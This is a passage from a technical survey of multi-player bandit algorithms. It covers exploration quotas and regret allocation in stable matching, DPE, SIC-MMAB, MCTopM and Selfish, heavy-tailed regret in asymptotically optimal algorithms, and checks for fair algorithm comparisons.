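For this problem, the many constraints of the Graves–Lai problem reduce to a short list. A pair (i, a) is eligible if arm a is not player i's stable arm and does not belong to a higher-priority player in the stable matching. The platform must try each eligible pair at least

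(2/Δ(i, a)²) log T

times, where Δ(i, a) is the difference between player i's means for its stable arm and for arm a.

These quotas are necessary for the same reason as in the Lai–Robbins bound, since raising μ(i, a) alone to just above player i's mean for its stable arm would change the stable matching. They are also sufficient. In any confusing instance, the highest-priority player whose stable arm changes must now prefer an arm that was already available to it, so its mean for that arm must have risen by at least the gap. The quota for this pair alone provides the required log T nats.

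The quotas determine how often the platform must try each pair, but not what the other players do in those rounds, so the other players' regret depends on the schedule.

### The same quotas with different losers

Xu and colleagues illustrate this with three players, listed in order of priority.

| | Arm 1 | Arm 2 | Arm 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player 1 | 1 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Player 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.9 |
| Player 3 | 0 | 0.99 | 1 |

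In the stable matching, every player has its favourite arm, so no player can have negative regret. The platform must try player 1 on arm 2 and player 2 on arm 3 for 200 log T rounds each, since both gaps are 0.1. It must also try player 1 on arm 3 for 2 log T rounds. Player 3 has no such requirement and takes whichever arm is left. The platform can choose among five assignments besides the stable matching.

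| Arms of players 1, 2 and 3 | Player 1's loss | Player 2's loss | Player 3's loss | Quota served |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 1, 3 | 0.1 | 1 | 0 | Player 1 on arm 2 |
| 2, 3, 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1 | Player 1 on arm 2 and player 2 on arm 3 |
| 1, 3, 2 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.01 | Player 2 on arm 3 |
| 3, 1, 2 | 1 | 1 | 0.01 | Player 1 on arm 3 |
| 3, 2, 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | Player 1 on arm 3 |

The platform can fill both large quotas at once by using the assignment 2, 3, 1 for 200 log T rounds. Players 1 and 2 lose only 0.1 per round, but player 3 gets arm 1, which is worthless to it. The assignment 3, 2, 1 fills the small quota in another 2 log T rounds.

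Alternatively, the platform can fill the large quotas separately, with 200 log T rounds each of 2, 1, 3 and 1, 3, 2, and use 3, 1, 2 for the small quota. Player 3 then loses almost nothing. Player 2 loses a full unit whenever player 1 tries arm 2, and must still do its own exploration. The next table gives the resulting coefficients of log T and those for an even mixture of the two schedules.

| Schedule | Player 1 | Player 2 | Player 3 | Total |
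|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large quotas together | 22 | 20 | 202 | 244 |
| Even mixture | 22 | 121 | 102.01 | 245.01 |
| Large quotas separately | 22 | 222 | 2.02 | 246.02 |

Player 1's coefficient is 22 in every case (200 × 0.1 plus 2 × 1), because it cannot try two arms in the same round. Xu and colleagues proved that the coefficients on which no player can improve without making another worse off are exactly

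(22, 220 − t, 4 + 0.99t), with t between −2 and 200.

The benchmark in this market is therefore a set of regret vectors, with one coefficient for each player. The totals in the table differ by less than 1%, but player 3's regret differs by a factor of 100. Over a million rounds, the schedule with the lowest total reduces the overall loss by about 28 units of reward but raises player 3's loss from 28 to about 2,790. Player 3 bears this loss so that the platform can learn the other two players' preferences. A comparison of total regret would rank this schedule first without showing how the loss is divided among the players.

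Weighting the players differently in the total does not easily produce a compromise. The weighted total is lowest at one end of the range unless player 2's weight is exactly 0.99 times player 3's, in which case every division gives the same total. Xu and colleagues therefore constructed policies that aim for a chosen division by estimating the means, computing a schedule that fills the estimated quotas, and following it. These policies can reach any point in the range asymptotically, although the target may have to be set for each instance.

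An ordinary index algorithm does not allow this choice. In a simulation over ten million rounds, the platform gave each player in turn the remaining arm with the highest KL-UCB index. The average regrets of players 1, 2 and 3 were 27.8, 32.9 and 252.4, in units slightly larger than log T. Player 3 had most of the regret, although nobody had designed the algorithm to produce that result.

The theorem is asymptotic, and the policies in the proof explore too cautiously to be useful at ordinary horizons. At ten million rounds, their cap on the estimated quotas would be 5, far below the 200 that two pairs in this example need. Xu and colleagues instead simulated a modified version, whose median total regret was 23% above the benchmark. The exact description of the attainable vectors applies only when every player has a different favourite arm.

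The result also depends on the central platform. The theorem assumes that every player always has an arm, but in the decentralised market of Sankararaman and colleagues, a player who loses a contest for an arm gets nothing in that round. The theorem therefore does not establish which divisions of regret the players could reach on their own.

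## Does matching the bound show that a multi-agent algorithm is good?

DPE attains the centralised constant on every instance with distinct means, so no uniformly good algorithm can have a smaller coefficient of log T on any of them. However, this result only concerns expected total regret in the limit of long horizons. Two algorithms can both match the bound even if one has an expected regret 10,000 higher than the other at every practical horizon.

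The leading term is small enough for the remaining terms to matter. With two players on the five-arm instance, DPE's coefficient is 5.94, and players who ignore their collisions can achieve 11.88 if they start with ranks. Over a million rounds, the leading terms differ by 82 units of reward. If DPE's remaining terms exceeded the other algorithm's by more than 82, the other algorithm would be better at that horizon, despite having twice the coefficient.

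### Terms that vanish in the limit

Apart from the leading term, DPE's regret comes from initialization, messages, and rounds in which the leader's list or estimates are wrong. Proutiere and Wang prove that the expected number of rounds in which the list is wrong, or the average of a listed arm is off by at least δ, is at most

8MK²(6K + 1/δ²),

where δ can be any number below half the smallest difference between neighbouring means. On the five-arm instance that difference is 0.1, so δ can be just under 0.05. With M = 2 and K = 5, the bound is then slightly over 400 × 430 = 172,000 rounds. Even if each of these rounds lost only 0.1, the total would be 17,200, about 200 times the leading term of 82 at a million rounds. The leading term would not catch up until after 10¹²⁰⁰ rounds.

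This figure is an upper bound from a proof, and it is probably far too high. Adding up the separate parts of the proof before their final simplification already reduces it to about 50,000. Many of the rounds it counts also add no regret, because an inaccurate average doesn't harm the followers while the list is correct. If the 0.5 arm had a mean of 0.41 instead, the bound would rise to 16 million, even though two players never need to know which of the two worst arms is better. The theorem proves that the constant is finite but gives almost no information about its size.

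SIC-MMAB's initialization has a much smaller regret bound. Boursier and Perchet give M(⌈K log T⌉ + 2K), which is 2 × (70 + 10) = 160 at a million rounds, about twice the centralised bound. This is also pessimistic. Two players on random separate arms lose 0.38 per round on average, so their regret over 80 rounds would be roughly 30, plus the loss from a few collisions. An asymptotic comparison still counts this term, because it grows with log T, but does not count DPE's 172,000 rounds.

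Boursier and Perchet state the complete guarantee for SIC-MMAB with three unspecified constants, so its value cannot be calculated for any instance. Readers can see how regret depends on the gaps and the number of players, but they cannot predict, for example, the regret of two players on five arms.

### Simulations of MCTopM and SIC-MMAB

Simulations can fill some of this gap. Besson and Kaufmann compared MCTopM with several other decentralised algorithms, all using KL-UCB indices. One was RhoRand, an older method in which each player aims for a randomly chosen rank in its own list of arms and draws a new rank after a collision. Most experiments used three arms with means 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9, or nine arms with means 0.1, 0.2, …, 0.9. Besson and Kaufmann ran each algorithm 1,000 times over 5,000 or 10,000 rounds and plotted the average regret and its distribution across runs. MCTopM also had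 the lowest regret on most of 500 random instances with nine arms and six players.

In their simulation with six players on the fixed nine-arm instance, MCTopM's regret grew with the same slope as the plotted lower bound, which was their mistaken bound with the extra factor of M. For this instance, the centralised constant is 8.1 and the mistaken one is 48.8, which correspond to regrets of about 69 and 416 at 5,000 rounds. One would expect the same agreement from six players who each learn alone, so it does not establish that MCTopM is optimal. Matching a line in simulation also does not show that the line is a valid lower bound.

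Boursier and Perchet tested SIC-MMAB against MCTopM with six players, nine Bernoulli arms and 500,000 rounds, averaging over 200 runs. The means were evenly spaced between 0.89 and 0.90, so the gap Δ between neighbouring arms was only 0.00125. When they varied Δ, MCTopM seemed to do better at the larger values. But on a logarithmic plot of regret against Δ, its slope was about twice as steep as SIC-MMAB's, in line with regret bounds that grow as 1/Δ² for MCTopM and 1/Δ for SIC-MMAB.

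In this experiment, a collision between two players adds about 1.8 to the regret, as much as 1,400 pulls of the best inferior arm, so the comparison depends largely on how well the players avoid collisions. The horizon is also short for such small gaps. The centralised formula gives a regret of about 3,700, while players who rotated through all nine arms without learning would lose only about 5,600. Boursier and Perchet estimate that SIC-MMAB would need a horizon nearly 40 times as long to finish exploring. The experiment therefore supports their claim about small gaps but does not test the logarithmic phase that the lower bound describes.

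### A rule that usually works

Selfish, another algorithm in Besson and Kaufmann's study, doesn't need collision sensing or the number of players. Each player runs an ordinary index algorithm on its own rewards and treats a zero reward from a collision like any other zero reward. Collisions lower an arm's average, so players tend to move away from arms that others are using. With nine arms, Selfish usually did better than RhoRand, even though RhoRand has more information.

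In the histogram for the three-arm instance with two players, Selfish had a regret of at least 5,000 over 5,000 rounds in 17 of 1,000 runs. That loss is more than 70% of all the reward available. The other three algorithms had a regret below 100 in every run. With three players, 11 Selfish runs failed in the same way.

A run fails when the two players' records become identical. This can happen with two arms whose means are 0.9 and 0.1. Half the time, the players start on different arms and swap in the second round, because each tries the arm it has not yet pulled. If both players succeed on the better arm and fail on the worse one, their records are identical after two rounds. They then compute the same indices, choose the same arm and collide. The collision adds the same zero to both records, so they choose the same arm again in the next round.

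The probability of such a start is ½ × 0.9² × 0.9² ≈ 0.328. The factors are the probabilities of starting on different arms (½), of two successes on the better arm (0.9²), and of two failures on the worse one (0.9²). Besson and Kaufmann found the general formula with a program that searched all possible openings of the game, and they counted 325 bad runs in a simulation of 1,000. They print the means for three arms beside these figures, but 0.328 is the value for two arms with means 0.9 and 0.1. The search covered UCB1 indices. It gave the same minimum failure probability for KL-UCB, but KL-UCB failed less often in simulations, and they could not explain the difference.

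They did not prove that the players keep colliding forever. According to Boursier and Perchet's survey, a later proof showed that Selfish has linear regret on machines with infinite precision, but whether it does on ordinary computers is still open. Rounding might make two arms' indices equal, and a random choice between them could then separate the players.

An average over runs can hide such failures. Besson and Kaufmann give the example of an algorithm whose regret is log T in 999 runs out of 1,000 and T in the other. At 5,000 rounds, the rare failure adds 5 to an average of about 8.5, but at a million rounds it adds 1,000 to an average of 14. A simulation may also miss the failure altogether, since the chance that no run fails is 37% with 1,000 runs and 82% with 200.

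### Rare runs with very large losses

Algorithms that attain the exact constant also fail in rare runs, and they do so because they attain it. In *The Fragility of Optimized Bandit Algorithms*, Fan and Glynn (2021) studied the distribution of a single learner's regret, defined in each run as the sum of the gaps of the arms it pulls. For Gaussian arms with known variance, they proved that every asymptotically optimal algorithm pulls the second-best arm more than x times in T rounds with probability about 1/x, up to factors that change more slowly than any power of x. This holds for x from any small power of T up to nearly T.

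The cause is unusually low early rewards from the best arm. Suppose rewards have variance 1, and a learner using KL-UCB receives a first reward from the best arm that is √(2 log x) below the second arm's mean. The best arm's index then stays below that mean until about round x, so the learner is unlikely to pull it again before then. If the gap between the arms is small, such a reward has probability about 1/x. Overestimating the inferior arm cannot do similar damage, because the learner keeps pulling that arm and soon corrects the error.

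Typical runs give no sign of the rare runs with very large regret. For two Gaussian arms with a gap of 0.1 and a million rounds, limit theorems that Fan and Glynn published in 2022 give a typical regret of about 276, with a standard deviation of about 105. If the learner abandons the best arm at the start, regret can reach 100,000. Such runs have a probability of only about one in a million, but they dominate the higher moments. The mean number of inferior pulls grows like log T, but the mean squared number grows almost in proportion to T.

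The heavy tail also explains the Lai–Robbins bound. A learner with a smaller constant would abandon arms on less evidence, so on some instances the probability of a loss above x would fall more slowly than 1/x. Its expected regret would then grow like a power of T, and it would not be uniformly good. Fan and Glynn use this argument to prove the bound in a new way.

Regret has a somewhat lighter tail with Bernoulli arms because a single reward cannot be worse than 0. When the means are 0.9 and 0.8, each 0 from the better arm adds log 5, or 1.61 nats, of evidence that its mean is below 0.8. If that arm starts with about log x / 1.61 zeros, KL-UCB does not pull it again until round x, and this happens with probability about x^(−1.43). For means of 0.8 and 0.7 the exponent is −1.34, and it approaches −1 as the two best means get closer.

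Panda and Agrawal (2026), in *Regret Tail Characterization of Optimal Bandit Algorithms with Generic Rewards*, extended the analysis to classes with more than one parameter. They proved that a generalized KL-UCB algorithm has tails no heavier than about 1/x when rewards are bounded or have a known bound on a suitable moment. They determined the exponent exactly for rewards that take finitely many known values, but a gap remains between the upper and lower bounds for the larger classes. The tail can be much lighter on particular instances. For example, if the best arm always gives a reward of 1, its early samples cannot make it look worse than it is.

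These theorems concern one learner, but the argument should carry over to any group that attains the centralised constant. With two players on the five-arm instance, if the 0.8 arm started badly enough, the group would use the 0.7 arm instead, with a tail exponent of about −1.34. In DPE, the followers have no records of their own, so they can't correct the leader.

### The cost of lighter tails

A learner can reduce the risk by requiring more evidence before it neglects an arm. Fan and Glynn multiply the evidence threshold in KL-UCB by 1 + b, for any b > 0. The tail exponent is then −(1 + b) or lower, and the coefficient of log T rises by a factor of 1 + b. With b = 0.5, a single learner's coefficient on the five-arm instance rises from 5.00 to 7.50, which adds about 35 to the leading term at a million rounds, and the tail exponent falls from −1.43 to −2.15. In simulations with Gaussian arms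 over 7,000 rounds, the measured exponents agreed with the theory for b between 0 and 0.75.

Judged by leading constants, the safer version would look 50% worse than the original. UCB1 shows the same trade-off, with a large constant in exchange for much better protection against bad starts. Apart from a small correction, it is the UCB algorithm with half the bonus and b = 3, so by Fan and Glynn's result its tail exponent is −4 or lower.

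The extra evidence also protects against errors in the model. If KL-UCB assumes a variance of 1 but the best arm's variance is 2, the tail exponent is −1/2 and expected regret grows at least roughly like √T. Correlated rewards have a similar effect even when the learner assumes the right family of distributions. In an example from Fan and Glynn, the best arm has mean 0.8, and its reward is 1 with probability 0.875 after a 1 and 0.5 after a 0. If the second-best mean is 0.7, the exponent is −0.58, compared with −1.34 for independent rewards, and regret again grows like a power of T.

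This matters for radio channels because, according to Boursier and Perchet's survey, researchers often regard a two-state Markov chain as a good model of primary users' activity. But the numbers from Fan and Glynn's example do not transfer directly, because their chain advances only when the learner pulls the arm, while a real channel changes whether or not the learner uses it.

### Does the model fit the application?

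In their survey, Boursier and Perchet argue that if algorithms that are good in theory perform badly in practice, the model is badly designed. The best algorithms rely on extensive communication through collisions, while real devices can exchange very little. The regret from this communication is small as a function of T but large as a function of the number of players, the number of arms and 1/Δ.

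With 50 devices and 100 channels, SIC-MMAB's first exploration phase takes 200 rounds in the published pseudocode, where each player starts by pulling each arm twice. The players then need 50 × 49 × 100 × 2 = 490,000 rounds to send one another their two-bit results. DPE avoids this exchange, but announcing each change to the leader's list still takes 49 × 151 = 7,399 rounds. A real device may not make that many transmissions. The device in the Rennes trial showed a clear benefit after only 129 transmissions on its three channels, and SIC-MMAB would have used 21 of those for initialization.

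The survey suggests that the model may be too simple in several ways. The numbers of players and arms may matter as much as the horizon, and recent work on single learners with very many arms found that simply pulling the arm with the best average reward does well. Sensing can fail when a device is out of range of another transmitter. Some modern networks let users share a channel at a reduced rate, so a collision need not destroy both messages.

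An algorithm can perform poorly even when its model's assumptions hold. SIC-MMAB seemed to do worse than MCTopM at larger gaps in simulations that satisfied all of SIC-MMAB's assumptions. The cause was the size of its constants at that horizon, which a more realistic model would not have changed.

The centralised bound is also worth keeping even if the algorithms that match it are impractical. A central controller can imitate any decentralised players, so the bound holds even if they cannot sense collisions, share a clock or send messages. The difference between a practical algorithm's regret and the bound is therefore an upper limit on the regret that better coordination could avoid. But if the means drift, or players come and go, the best assignment changes over time and the benchmark has to change with it.

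### Checks for a fair comparison

The comparison between SIC-MMAB and MCTopM shows how much two algorithms can differ before anyone measures their regret.

| | SIC-MMAB | MCTopM |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback | Collision sensing | Statistic sensing |
| Known in advance | K, T and a common starting time | K and M |
| Guarantee for exploration | Centralised order, unspecified constant | M times the centralised constant |
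| Growth of total guarantee as gaps shrink | 1/Δ | 1/Δ² |

Neither kind of feedback includes the other, since a player with statistic sensing cannot detect a collision when the arm's draw is 0. One algorithm could therefore have lower regret because its players get better information, not because its method is better. The third row compares an order with an exact constant, so it does not show which algorithm explores less on a given instance.

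Definitions of regret also need checking. As printed, the definition in Proutiere and Wang counts the mean of a player's arm as its reward, even in a collision. Two players who always collided on the 0.9 arm would have a regret of −0.1 per round, although they receive no reward. Their theorem still holds if collisions are counted as zero reward, because DPE's expected number of collisions is bounded, but the two definitions would give very different results for an algorithm with frequent collisions.

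Testing a claim about the coefficient of log T requires measuring regret at several horizons long enough for logarithmic growth, because a single measurement cannot separate the coefficient from an additive constant. If the application ends before regret becomes logarithmic, the regret measured when it ends, or the minimax rate, is more informative than the asymptotic coefficient.

Finally, a comparison should report how regret varies across runs, and should compute regret from the means of the arms pulled, counting collisions as zero. Regret computed from actual rewards is too noisy. If two players always use the 0.9 and 0.8 arms without colliding, the random draws alone give their regret a standard deviation of 500 over a million rounds, six times the centralised bound. A 95% chance of seeing a failure that occurs once in 1,000 runs requires about 3,000 runs. At a horizon T of a million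 rounds, a failure with probability near 1/T would require about three million, so for the algorithms that match the bound, the size of this risk has to be determined by proof.
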